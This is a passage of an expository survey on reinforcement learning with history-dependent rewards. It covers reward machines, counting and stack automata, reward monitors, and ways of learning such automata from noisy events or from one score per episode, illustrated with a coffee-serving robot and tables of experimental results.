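If an order and a delivery happen in the same step, the robot receives the reward for the delivery and the next state is "open order". An ignored order stays open. If someone orders and the robot then delivers two cups, the rewards are 0, +6 and −4, although the two deliveries may look the same to a robot that observes only which room it is in.

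The agent learns in the product of the environment and the machine, where each state is a pair $(s, u)$. When an action takes the environment from $s$ to $s'$, the machine moves to $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$. The reward is Markovian because it depends only on the current pair, the action and the next environment state. The construction assumes that history affects only the reward. In regular decision processes, history also affects the next state, so the memory has to keep the information needed to predict both.

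The labelling function can detect an order only if the environment's state shows it, so that state must include both the room and whether someone is currently ordering. With five rooms, this gives 10 environment states, and the product has only 20 pairs of environment and memory states. By comparison, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of 20 environment states.

Ordinary Q-learning works once its table has a separate estimate $Q(s,u,a)$ for each machine state. Consider the three cups from the earlier example, with the same step size of 0.1 and counting only immediate rewards. The first cup, which someone ordered, raises the estimate for serving with an open order from 0 to 0.6. The next two, which nobody ordered, lower the separate estimate for serving without an open order to −0.4 and then −0.76. With more practice, the two estimates approach 6 and −4 instead of blending into −1, so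 the robot learns to serve only when there is an order. Because the product is an MDP, any guarantee that an algorithm has for MDPs also holds here.

### Updating every machine state from one step

An agent that can read the machine's table can learn more from each step. Suppose the robot delivers a cup that nobody ordered and receives −4. The table shows that the same delivery would have earned +6 with an open order, so the robot can also update its estimate for that case, even if it has never served a cup that someone wanted.

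Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After every real step with events $\sigma$, the agent creates one experience for each machine state $\bar u$:

$$\big(s,\ \bar u,\ a,\ \delta_r(\bar u, \sigma),\ s',\ \delta_u(\bar u, \sigma)\big)$$

It then applies the Q-learning update to all of them. A robot that wanders into the office before it has coffee still learns how to reach the office, which it will need to do later.

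Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy. The proof assumes that the environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with the same probability in every machine state. If people stopped placing orders while one was already open, this assumption would fail, and some of the invented experiences would have the wrong probabilities. The environment state would then have to record the open order.

In tests on a grid-world office with four tasks, CRM quickly learned the best policy for all of them, while plain Q-learning on the product was much slower. The gap was larger in a Minecraft-like world, where rewards were harder to find. In another test, a simulated running robot with six joints received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With CRM, it averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps by the end of training. Without CRM, the same underlying algorithm still did no better than random movement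 after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

They also tried a hierarchical method, which learns a separate skill for each transition in the machine. It often learned faster at first but settled on a worse policy. The running robot managed about 6 laps, because each skill was trained only to reach the next turning point as soon as possible. The robot arrived at full speed and overshot, whereas the robot trained with CRM learned to slow down before turning. The hierarchical method did better when the robot had to run straight through a series of checkpoints and received a reward only at the last one. Speed did no harm there, and the robot reached the end in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 in some runs and was unreliable, since its invented experiences, like the real ones, rarely contained a reward.

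The machine can also supply extra rewards during training, which is called reward shaping. A program first computes the value $v^*(u)$ of each machine state as if the agent could choose events freely. It then adds $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to every reward, with $\Phi(u) = -v^*(u)$ for ordinary states and 0 for final ones. This does not change which policies are best, but it can give the agent extra reward for failing. In one task, a robot had to fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ended the episode and, with $\gamma = 0.9$, brought an extra reward of 0.9 if the robot did not yet have coffee and 1 if it did. Shaping helped CRM and Q-learning in the grid worlds but not in the continuous environments.

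### Counters and stacks

A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express sequences, loops and conditions, but no finite number of states lets it count without limit. For example, a machine that checks whether a robot returned as many cups as it took needs 101 states to handle up to 100 cups, and more states to handle 101.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the automaton. Each transition can change the counters and depend on whether each is zero. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot collects a random amount of mail, makes the matching number of coffees and delivers everything. The automaton for this task has three non-final states and two counters, however much mail there is. An ordinary reward machine needs a state for each combination of stage and count. Two counters are enough in principle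 to simulate any computer program.

In their main experiment, an agent had to visit a square marked A until the letter changed to B, then visit B and C, and finally visit D as many times as it had visited A. One counting automaton covered every possible number of visits, and over 40 runs it needed fewer steps of experience than reward machines did. The reward machines were at a disadvantage because the researchers had to build a separate machine and train a separate policy for each number of visits.

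A small automaton can still create a large learning problem, because the agent's state has to include the counter values. If an episode lasts 100 steps and each step can add 1 to a counter, an automaton with three states and two counters gives up to $3 \times 100 \times 100 = 30{,}000$ combinations for every state of the environment.

A stack is another kind of memory, in which the automaton adds and removes symbols only at the top. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze in which the agent has to find a treasure and then retrace its exact route to the exit. On the way in, the machine adds each direction the agent moves to the stack. On the way out, the agent has to move in the opposite direction to the one on top, which the machine then removes.

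A 20-step route has $4^{20}$ possible stacks, or about a trillion. But the agent needs only the top symbol to choose its next move, so it has just five cases to consider: four directions and an empty stack. The machine still keeps the whole route in order to compute the rewards. The researchers trained agents in mazes of three sizes:

| What the agent sees | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
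| Top symbol of the stack | learned | learned | learned |
| Whole stack | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, with plain Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, with counterfactual updates | failed | failed | failed |

The counters did badly partly because they had to store the route as one large number, and the work needed to update that number grew exponentially with the length of the route. Varricchione and colleagues think this is why many episodes in the larger mazes ran into a time limit.

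The top symbol on the stack isn't always enough. In a delivery task with several shops of each type, agents using a hierarchical method learned faster when they saw the next two stops, probably because they could choose a shop that was convenient for both. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top $k$ symbols are enough, but it requires solving the problem with the whole stack first, so it doesn't save any work.

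They also compared a memory given to the agent with one it had to learn. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then indicate whether each number was odd or even, in reverse order. On the larger of two maps, an agent with a stack machine learned to do this consistently, but an agent with a recurrent neural network, which can carry information from one step to the next, did not. The second agent had a harder problem because it had to discover what to remember.

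### Events with values

In the machines so far, an event either happens or doesn't, so if people can order any number of cups, a designer needs a separate event for each number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this by using a language developed for checking software while it runs. A rule in this language can store the number of cups ordered and compare it with the number delivered later. A program called a reward monitor applies the rule to the sequence of events to compute rewards.

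In their test, a square showed a number from 1 to 10, and the agent later had to visit another square that many times. The reward monitor worked for all ten numbers. Counting automata built for numbers up to 3 failed on larger ones, but a designer could extend them by adding an event for each new number. On the numbers both could handle, a counting automaton with counterfactual updates learned faster than the monitor.

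In a second experiment, Donnelly and colleagues tested whether the agent needs to see the memory or only the rewards computed from it. They fixed the number at 1 and trained agents for 1,000 episodes. Agents that saw the monitor's state learned to succeed every time. An older system computed rewards from the same rule but hid the monitor's state, and its agent never learned the task reliably.

Since the monitor can store any number, it may have infinitely many states, and tabular learning is then not guaranteed to converge. The experiments avoided this by using tasks that needed only finitely many states.

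Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use values for a different purpose. A reward that arrives only when a formula becomes true can be very rare, so they let every statement have a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, "eventually" takes the highest so far, and "always" takes the lowest so far. In cart-pole, for instance, a pole that leans by up to 0.209 radians is balanced to the degree

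$$\frac{0.209 - |\text{angle}|}{0.209}$$

so a lean of 0.1 radians gives about 0.52. The monitor stores the running highest and lowest values in registers and outputs a reward at every step.

They compared this approach with true-or-false formulas and with each environment's original handwritten reward. The table shows the average share of the task that agents completed over the course of training, in 5 of the 12 environments:

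| Environment | Handwritten reward | True-or-false formula | Formula with degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

Graded formulas did better than true-or-false formulas in 11 of the 12 environments, though often by little. The handwritten reward still beat the graded formulas in 9 environments, in some cases perhaps because it used information that was unavailable to the agent and therefore to the formula.

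The product that Adalat and Belardinelli define also has a gap, because it includes the monitor's state but not its registers. Suppose the reward is the highest level a cup has reached so far, and the cup is now 30% full. The reward is 0.9 if the highest level was 90% and 0.3 if the cup has never been fuller than it is now, but the environment and monitor states can be the same in both cases. To make this reward Markovian, the agent's state would also have to include the register.

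### Who runs the automaton

In all these methods, a designer writes the rule for the reward. The methods differ in what runs the automaton and where its events come from. *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) separates the automaton from the agent most clearly. Its bolt is a separate device that has its own sensors and runs automata built from temporal-logic formulas. The bolt sends the agent an extra reward and a code for the current state of the automata. The agent adds the reward to its own reward and the code to its own state representation.

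One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot can detect where people and items are, but only the bolt can detect who each person is, how old they are and what they have already received. The bolt's rule is that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to make all four deliveries correctly after about a minute. In the video game Breakout, two agents with the same bolt learned to clear the bricks column by column from left to right. The agent that could move and shoot took 5 minutes to learn this, and the one that could only move took an hour on a slightly smaller wall.

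The agent doesn't need to know what the bolt's sensors measure, but its own observations have to be related to them. The party guests sat in fixed places, so the robot could learn which table should not get alcohol without knowing anyone's age. If the guests changed seats, the robot could not tell who was the minor before serving.

| Method | What runs the automaton | What supplies the events |
|---|---|---|
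| Temporal formulas for planners | the planning program, which builds it into the MDP | a complete model of the environment |
| Reward machines, with or without counters or a stack | the agent's own learning program | a labelling function from the designer |
| Runtime Monitoring Language | a separate monitor connected to the environment | code that converts each step into an event |
| Formulas with degrees | a monitor built from the formula | a labelling function that returns numbers |
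| Restraining bolt | a separate device | the device's own sensors |

An agent with a reward machine can compute its own reward at every step, so nobody has to watch it or remember what it did. Sutton and Barto's rule still applies, so the agent must not be able to change the machine or the labelling function. The external evaluator's only remaining job is to detect events. This is trivial in a grid world, because the program knows where everything is, but a robot in a home would have to recognise from sound and images that someone has asked for coffee.

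Mistakes in detecting events can also have lasting effects. If the labelling function misses an order, the machine stays in "no open order", and the robot receives −4 for a cup that someone wanted. If the function detects an order that nobody placed, the robot can collect +6 for an unwanted cup, no matter how much later it delivers the cup. The methods in the table assume that events are detected correctly and that someone has already written down the rule. Gaon and Brafman dropped the second assumption by having the agent infer the automaton from its own rewards, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also deals with events that the agent may detect wrongly.

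## Learning the reward's memory from experience and unreliable sensors

A coffee robot may not be told that its reward depends on orders. It then has to work out from its own history why identical deliveries sometimes bring a reward of 6 and sometimes −4. If a finite automaton can compute the reward, the robot can try to reconstruct that automaton while it learns a policy. The two tasks affect each other because a wrong automaton leads to a poor policy, which collects uninformative histories.

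### Merging examples and asking questions

Gaon and Brafman paired two reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and R-max, with two ways of learning automata. R-max estimates the environment's transition probabilities and assigns the highest possible reward to any action the agent hasn't tried often enough in a given state. The automata only accept or reject a history, so the agent learns a separate automaton for each kind of reward.

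The first automaton learner, EDSM, works from stored histories. It builds a tree with a node for every beginning of a history. This tree reproduces the data but predicts nothing beyond it. To generalise, EDSM merges nodes, as long as no merged node would contain both a rewarded and an unrewarded history. If the robot has earned a reward for a delivery after one order, and EDSM merges "one order" with "two orders", the automaton will also predict a reward for a delivery after two. A wrong merge early on can ruin the final result.

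The second learner, L\*, dates from 1987 and selects the histories it needs. A membership query checks whether a sequence ends in a reward. An equivalence query checks whether the current automaton is correct and, if not, returns a sequence that the automaton gets wrong. L\* was designed for a teacher who knows the answers, but Gaon and Brafman's agent has no teacher, so it answers a membership query by carrying out the sequence and keeps an automaton until some history contradicts it.

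They prove that the versions with L\* converge to an optimal policy in the limit if a finite automaton can compute the reward, the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state with some minimum probability. The agent will then eventually complete any sequence that L\* queries and find a counterexample to any wrong automaton. The proof doesn't bound how long this takes, and it doesn't cover EDSM. The program they tested also differed from the one in the proof, because it recorded a sequence as unrewarded after a fixed number of failed attempts.

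In the lever-pulling tasks, L\* did much better than EDSM. The agent can pull levers in any order, so it can answer membership queries easily. EDSM often produced automata with too many states or the wrong rule.

The task was harder for the robot that cleaned stains and picked fruit. Its moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time, and cleaning and picking failed 40% of the time, so it could rarely produce a requested sequence. When picking fruit earned a reward only after the robot had cleaned both stains, L\* built large automata that fitted one particular map, and EDSM did better. When the reward required two moves to the right just before picking, L\* found the best policy after about 10 million steps, while EDSM got stuck on a worse one. With both rewards active, none of the four combinations found the best policy.

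Gaon and Brafman attribute much of this to how the agent explores. An agent that has found one reward tends to repeat the path that led to it, so it collects few histories that could show which parts of the path mattered.

### Answering questions by acting

Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, used a version of L\* that learns an automaton that outputs rewards, as a reward machine does. Their agent has to learn only the reward rule. It already knows the environment's transition probabilities, has a labelling function, and can return to the start at any time.

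For the coffee robot, L\* would fill in a table like this one:

| Events so far | Reward if an order comes next | Reward if a delivery comes next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −4 |
| order | 0 | +6 |
| delivery | 0 | −4 |
| order, order | 0 | +6 |
| order, delivery | 0 | −4 |

The table has only two distinct rows, so the automaton has two states. "None", "delivery" and "order, delivery" share one state, and "order" and "order, order" share the other. Adding one more event to either state leads to a row already in the table, so L\* stops making queries and proposes a machine. In this case, it is the same machine that a designer would write by hand.

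Suppose, however, that the owner never wants more than two cups a day. The proposed machine predicts +6 for the third cup she orders, but the robot receives −4. This counterexample shows that "none" and "order, delivery" are different situations. The next event brings the same reward in both, but if two more orders and deliveries follow, the last cup brings +6 after "none" and −4 after "order, delivery". L\* adds a longer test like this one to the table as a new column, which splits the state, and makes further queries until the table is complete again.

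Carrying out a requested sequence is a planning problem, because the robot can't place orders itself and its movements may fail. Rens and colleagues extend the environment's state with a counter for how much of the sequence has happened so far. Standard software then finds the strategy that is most likely to complete the sequence, or the one that needs the fewest steps on average, including restarts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $\alpha$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

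$$1 - (1-\alpha)^n$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, 20 attempts succeed almost 99% of the time.

Once the agent has a machine, it follows the best policy for that machine. Rens and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent then either earns the long-run average reward that the machine predicts or finds a counterexample. A wrong machine can go undetected if it omits a large reward for something the agent has no reason to try. To guard against this, an expert supplies an average reward she knows is achievable. If the machine predicts less than that, it must be wrong, and the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. The agent is then certain to reach the expert's figure eventually, although it may never find the best policy.

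In three small simulated worlds, the agent needed on average 835, 6,060 and 850 membership queries. The largest number was for an office robot that delivered mail and doughnuts on request and had nine kinds of event to consider. The method clearly outperformed a neural network that received a count of past events, but this was a weak baseline because the counts didn't show the order of the events.

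### Finding the events as well

Rens and colleagues' agent has to discover how events affect rewards, but it is told in advance which events to look for. The method in Hyde and Santos's *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) doesn't need this information. It treats every transition from one state to another as a possible event and looks for the few that affect rewards.

It starts from conflicts, meaning cases where the same state, action and next state earned different rewards. If the robot once earned +6 for handing over a cup and another time lost 4, something earlier in the two trajectories must explain the difference. The method assigns a machine state to every step of the conflicting trajectories. Let $I_{s,a,s',i,j}$ be 1 if the transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ moves the machine from state $i$ to state $j$, and 0 otherwise. A version with an extra index $r$ also records the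 reward. The method then solves

$$\min \sum_{s,a,s'} \sum_{i \neq j} I_{s,a,s',i,j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j I_{s,a,s',i,j} \le 1, \quad \sum_r I_{s,a,r,s',i,j} \le 1$$

The first constraint allows each transition only one effect on a given machine state, and the second allows it only one reward for a given pair of starting and ending machine states. Further constraints make every trajectory start in the same machine state and make each later step start in the state where the previous one ended. The sum counts the transitions that change the machine's state, so minimising it favours the simplest explanation. The program starts with two machine states and adds another whenever no solution exists.

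The simplest explanation can still be wrong. If the robot happened to pass a window before every wanted delivery and no others, the window would explain the rewards as well as the orders do. Hyde and Santos saw large swings in early performance, which they attribute to mistakes like this. The agent usually corrected these mistakes quickly, because acting on a wrong explanation soon produced a new conflict.

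On four tasks in a grid-world office, the agent ended up with an optimal policy every time. It needed few conflicting trajectories, but the computation grew steeply:

| Task | Conflicting trajectories | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee to the office | about 4 | 0.1 seconds |
| Bring mail to the office | about 8 | 0.6 seconds |
| Bring both | about 39 | 70 minutes |
| Visit four rooms in order | about 44 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

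Rewards along the way can make the problem much easier. In another task, an agent had to cook, eat and leave, and its rewards depended on how long it had cooked. The solver's total time was about 4 seconds when the agent received a reward at each stage, and about 1,100 seconds when it received the same sum at the end. When the task also included washing up, the solver took about 154 seconds with rewards at each stage, but found no stable solution in more than 27 hours with a single reward at the end. An early reward helps to explain later ones because it shows which path the agent took.

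To save time, Hyde and Santos assumed that the machine never returns to a state it has left. This didn't matter for their tasks, but the coffee robot goes back and forth between "open order" and "no open order". A day with ten orders and ten deliveries could therefore need 21 states instead of 2. The method also requires noise-free rewards and a finite set of environment states.

### Noisy rewards

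Any method that looks for exact contradictions handles noise poorly. If a wanted cup earns 5.8 one day and 6.1 the next, the learner searches for an event that explains the difference, and the automaton keeps growing. Gaon and Brafman left this problem open because random rewards are hard to tell apart from rewards that depend on history.

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, let each transition of the machine output a probability distribution instead of a number. The agent has to know a limit $\epsilon$ on how far a reward can stray from its mean $\mu$, for example from a sensor's specifications. A machine is consistent with the data if every observed reward $r$ satisfies

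$$|r - \mu| \le \epsilon$$

When a new reward breaks this rule, the algorithm first tries to adjust the means. If no adjustment works, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far. It doesn't need the exact distributions, because two machines with the same means lead to the same optimal policy.

The limit has to be reasonably tight. With $\epsilon = 1$, rewards of +6 and −4 can't come from the same transition, so the coffee robot has to look for a cause. With $\epsilon = 5$, a single transition with a mean of 1 could produce both, and the robot would never discover that orders matter. Corazza and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur and prove that their algorithm then converges to an optimal policy in the limit.

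They compared it with two alternatives in a mining task, where the price of ore varied, and a farming task. One ignored noise and ran out of time in both tasks. The other repeated each surprising trajectory and averaged the rewards. It learned more slowly in the mining task and got stuck in the farming task, where the same trajectory rarely happened twice. Without noise, all three did equally well.

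### A guarantee when the machine's state is visible

The results so far guarantee success only in the limit. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) bounds the number of mistakes, but for an easier problem. A separate monitor reports which state the machine is in after every step, so the paper's algorithm, QR-Max, doesn't infer the memory from rewards. The agent learns how that state changes and what rewards it brings.

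QR-Max uses the fact that the machine's state $u$ has no effect on how the environment moves:

$$P(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\,P(u' \mid u, s')$$

A robot that has learned the route from the kitchen to the office without an order doesn't have to relearn it when it has one. Ordinary R-max, applied to pairs of environment and machine states, would learn the route separately for each machine state.

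Let $m_E$ and $m_U$ be the numbers of samples that the agent needs for each environment transition and each machine transition. The total that it may have to collect is

$$N = |\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,m_E + |\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{U}|\,m_U$$

With 100 environment states, 4 actions, 10 machine states, and the values of 39 and 1 from the experiments, $N$ is 16,600. Ordinary R-max would need 156,000. Trapasso and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal on at most $(HN/p)\log(N/\delta)$ steps, ignoring constants. Here $H$ is how far ahead rewards still matter, and $p$ is a lower bound on the agent's chance of reaching something unfamiliar whenever its policy is not yet good enough.

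The table shows the average number of steps that four algorithms needed to match an optimal policy in three grid worlds:

| Algorithm | 10 × 10 grid | 12 × 9 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-Max | 14,483 | 24,222 | 20,150 |
| QR-Max, given the machine | 4,150 | 3,125 | 5,630 |
| R-max | 49,759 | 272,080 | 82,000 |
| Q-learning, given the machine | 162,040 | 225,140 | 9,910,340 |

In the largest grid, a nearby coffee machine gave a reward of 1 and a more distant one gave 1,000. Q-learning spent millions of steps on the nearer one.

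### When sensors misreport events

In most of these methods, an agent that learns the reward rule still depends on a labelling function or monitor to report events correctly.

A small error rate can have large effects because the machine remembers its mistakes. Suppose the robot's order detector gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, and nobody orders anything for 100 steps. The chance of at least one false alarm is

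$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A single false alarm puts the machine in "open order", where it stays until the next delivery. So if the detector is wrong 1% of the time, the memory has a 63% chance of being wrong after 100 steps.

Rare events make individual alarms unreliable too. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives an example with coffee machines on 2 of the 108 squares in a grid. The sensor is 99% accurate both on squares with coffee and on squares without it. When it detects coffee, the probability that coffee is really there is

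$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 65\%$$

The other 106 squares produce so many chances for a false alarm that about a third of all alarms are false.

The agent can allow for this by keeping a belief $b_t(u)$, the probability that the machine is in state $u$. After each step, it considers every set of events $\sigma$ that might have happened:

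$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_{u,\sigma} P(\sigma)\, b_t(u)\, \mathbf{1}\left[\delta_u(u,\sigma) = u'\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if those events would move the machine from $u$ to $u'$, and 0 otherwise. After one alarm, the agent in the example is 65% sure that it has coffee. After a second, it is 88% sure, because both alarms would have to be false for it to have none. This calculation treats the two alarms as independent evidence. If both are caused by a red bin near the sensor that looks like a coffee machine, the second alarm adds no evidence, and the agent becomes too confident.

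### Learning a machine from doubtful events

In 2024, Li, Chen and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning with a neural network that received both the environment's state and a belief over machine states. Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, uses the same kind of network but also learns the machine from the unreliable events.

Each trajectory gives Prob-IRM a list of probabilities, such as a 90% chance of coffee at one step and a 1% chance at the next. The program draws ten definite versions of each list at random, so the coffee appears at the first of these steps in about nine of them. Versions that come up often get a higher weight. A logic-based learner then looks for the machine $M$ with the lowest score:

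$$\text{score}(M) = \text{length}(M) + \sum_{\text{examples } M \text{ gets wrong}} \text{weight}$$

This learner can ignore an unlikely example if explaining it would make the machine too long. If it had to fit every example, it would add states to explain each sensor error.

A single contradiction no longer proves that the machine is wrong, since the sensor may have been wrong instead. Prob-IRM therefore compares its belief with the outcome at the end of each episode. If the agent succeeded and had given success a probability of 65%, the error is $-\ln 0.65 \approx 0.43$. If it had given success only 10%, the error is about 2.3. Prob-IRM looks for a new machine when the average error exceeds 0.6, and adopts the new one only if it scores better.

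The researchers tested Prob-IRM in a grid-world office, using 50 random maps, and in a simulated pool where the agent had to touch moving coloured balls. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first events in each task could be unreliable, and their detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. The researchers compared Prob-IRM with three methods that used the same underlying reinforcement learning algorithm. One had a correct machine written by hand and kept a belief over its states. Another learned a machine but treated every sensor detection as correct, and the third used a recurrent neural network as its memory.

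| Task | Prob-IRM | Learned machine that trusts sensors | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch coffee | solved at all noise levels | only without noise | failed |
| Fetch coffee and mail | solved at all noise levels | only without noise | failed |
| Visit four places in order | solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | only without noise | failed |
| Touch three colours in order | solved at all noise levels | only without noise | much slower |
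| Touch three colours, partly in any order | solved at all noise levels | only without noise | slower, but solved |
| Touch four colours in order | solved at all noise levels | failed | failed |

Prob-IRM generally came close to the handwritten machine's final performance, though it often took longer because it had to find a machine first. Its weaker result at 80% came from one especially difficult set of maps. The learner that treated its sensor readings as correct failed on the last task even without noise because its search for a machine ran out of time.

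When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were unreliable, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. False alarms gradually raised the handwritten machine's belief that the task was finished, which could end an episode too early. The learned machine's belief rose more slowly. So a correct description of the task is not always the best memory for an agent with poor sensors.

Long tasks remain difficult. With sensors at 80%, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, got worse at four and mostly failed at five. If each detection is right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51% of attempts and all five in only 33%, before counting false alarms. In another test, the event detectors were linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. Agents using either Prob-IRM or the handwritten machine then learned suboptimal policies.

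### What still comes from outside

Each of these methods removes some of the designer's work and leaves the rest:

| Method | Information about events | Other outside information |
|---|---|---|
| Gaon and Brafman | raw states and actions | exact rewards, with each kind recognisable |
| Rens and colleagues | exact named events | exact rewards, transition probabilities, resets and an expert's target |
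| Hyde and Santos | raw states and actions | exact rewards |
| Corazza and colleagues | exact event labels | noisy rewards and a limit on the noise |
| Trapasso and colleagues | the machine's current state | rewards from the environment and the machine |
| Prob-IRM | a probability for each event | how reliable the sensors are, and whether each episode succeeded |

All of these methods need outside feedback while they learn, because a counterexample is a mismatch between the machine's prediction and the evaluator's report. If the owner is out when the robot tries a sequence, the robot learns nothing about it. Prob-IRM needs the least frequent feedback, a verdict at the end of each episode, but it assumes this verdict is always right. The researchers suggest a person could provide the verdict.

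Once the robot has learned the right machine, it no longer needs its owner's rewards. But if she later decides she doesn't want coffee after five o'clock, its predictions will be wrong, and it will have no counterexample to correct them.

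## What it costs to see only one score per trajectory

The people who judged the laundry robots gave each attempt a single outcome reward, and a hospital's records may show only whether a patient recovered. The agent then has to work out which of its actions contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment. How much extra experience this takes depends on what the score measures.

In the simpler case, every step has a Markovian reward and the score is the sum of these rewards. The task is still an MDP, but the agent sees only the total. In the harder case, the objective is not a sum. For example, the coffee robot's owner might count a day as good only if every cup was right.

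### Solving for the step rewards

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied the simpler case, in which the agent sees the states and actions in each episode but only the sum of the rewards. They note that people who have to rate every screen of an interface may lose patience and rate the interface lower.

Suppose that a household robot does three chores a day. Its owner values washing a dish at $w$, watering a plant at $p$ and tidying a shelf at $t$, but gives only one score each evening:

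| Day | Chores | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wash, wash, water | 1.8 | $2w + p = 1.8$ |
| 2 | wash, water, tidy | 1.5 | $w + p + t = 1.5$ |
| 3 | water, water, tidy | 1.8 | $2p + t = 1.8$ |

The first equation gives $p = 1.8 - 2w$, and the third then gives $t = 1.8 - 2p = 4w - 1.8$. Substituting both into the second gives $3w = 1.5$, so washing is worth 0.5, watering 0.8 and tidying 0.2. The robot has recovered all three rewards without observing any of them individually.

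The robot needs enough days, and those days must vary. If it had watered once and tidied twice on the third day, the new equation would have been $p + 2t = 1.2$. This is twice the second equation minus the first, so it adds no information, and many different rewards would fit all three scores.

Noise is a bigger problem. If the owner's good mood raises the second day's score from 1.5 to 1.8, the solution becomes 0.6 for every chore, and the differences between them disappear. With noisy scores, Efroni and colleagues therefore use many episodes and choose the rewards that fit best overall:

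$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{l=1}^{k} \Big(\sum_{s,a} d_l(s,a)\, r(s,a) - V_l\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2$$

Here $d_l(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ during episode $l$, and $V_l$ is that episode's score. The last term keeps the estimates from becoming extreme while data are scarce. The formula uses the actual visit counts, so the agent can estimate rewards correctly even if it doesn't yet know the transition probabilities.

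The agent also has to choose policies that produce informative episodes. One method picks the policy that maximizes estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, but finding that policy is computationally hard in general. Thompson sampling needs less computation. It adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the data are less informative, and then solves the resulting MDP as if the rewards were correct.

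The next table gives bounds on regret over $K$ episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. There are $S$ states and $A$ actions, each episode has $H$ steps, and each step's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Feedback and method | Transition probabilities | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| One score, uncertainty bonus | known | $SAH\sqrt{K}$ |
| One score, Thompson sampling | known | $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$ |
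| One score, Thompson sampling with a bonus for unfamiliar transitions | unknown | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$ |
| Per-step rewards, best possible | unknown | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ |

The third bound assumes that $SA$ is at least $H$. In every row, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, so the agent learns the task from totals alone. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the third bound is about 400 times the last one. Efroni and colleagues leave open how far their bounds can be improved, so part of this gap may come from the method or its analysis.

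### One good-or-bad label per episode

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reduce the feedback to a single label, good or bad. They assume that the label follows a logistic model:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w \cdot \phi(\tau)$$

The vector $\phi(\tau)$ describes the trajectory $\tau$ with $d$ numbers, for example by recording which action the agent took in which state at each step. The agent knows $\phi(\tau)$ but has to learn the weights $w$. Each step may add a fixed amount to $z$, but the chance of a good label is a nonlinear function of $z$, so the objective is not a sum of step rewards.

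Because of this curve, the best policy can depend on history. Suppose the coffee robot has one cup left to make. A familiar recipe leaves $z$ unchanged, and an experimental one raises or lowers it by 2 with equal probability.

| $z$ before the last cup | Chance of a good label, familiar recipe | Chance of a good label, experimental recipe |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 26% |
| +2 | 88% | 74% |

The robot should experiment after a bad day and play it safe after a good one, even if the kitchen and the order are the same.

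The algorithm estimates $w$ by logistic regression and the transition probabilities by counting. It adds bonuses for uncertainty about both and follows the policy that looks best with those bonuses included. Chatterji and colleagues prove that its regret over $N$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{N}$, multiplied by a polynomial in $H$, $S$, $A$ and $d$ and by a factor that depends on how steep the model can be.

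They assume that $w$ has length at most $B$, a known number, and that $\phi(\tau)$ has length at most 1, so $z$ stays between $-B$ and $B$. The steepness factor can grow roughly as $e^{B/2}$, which is about 150 for $B = 10$, because labels carry little information where the curve is flat. At $z = -10$, for example, only about one episode in 22,000 gets a good label, so the agent needs a very long time to notice a small improvement.

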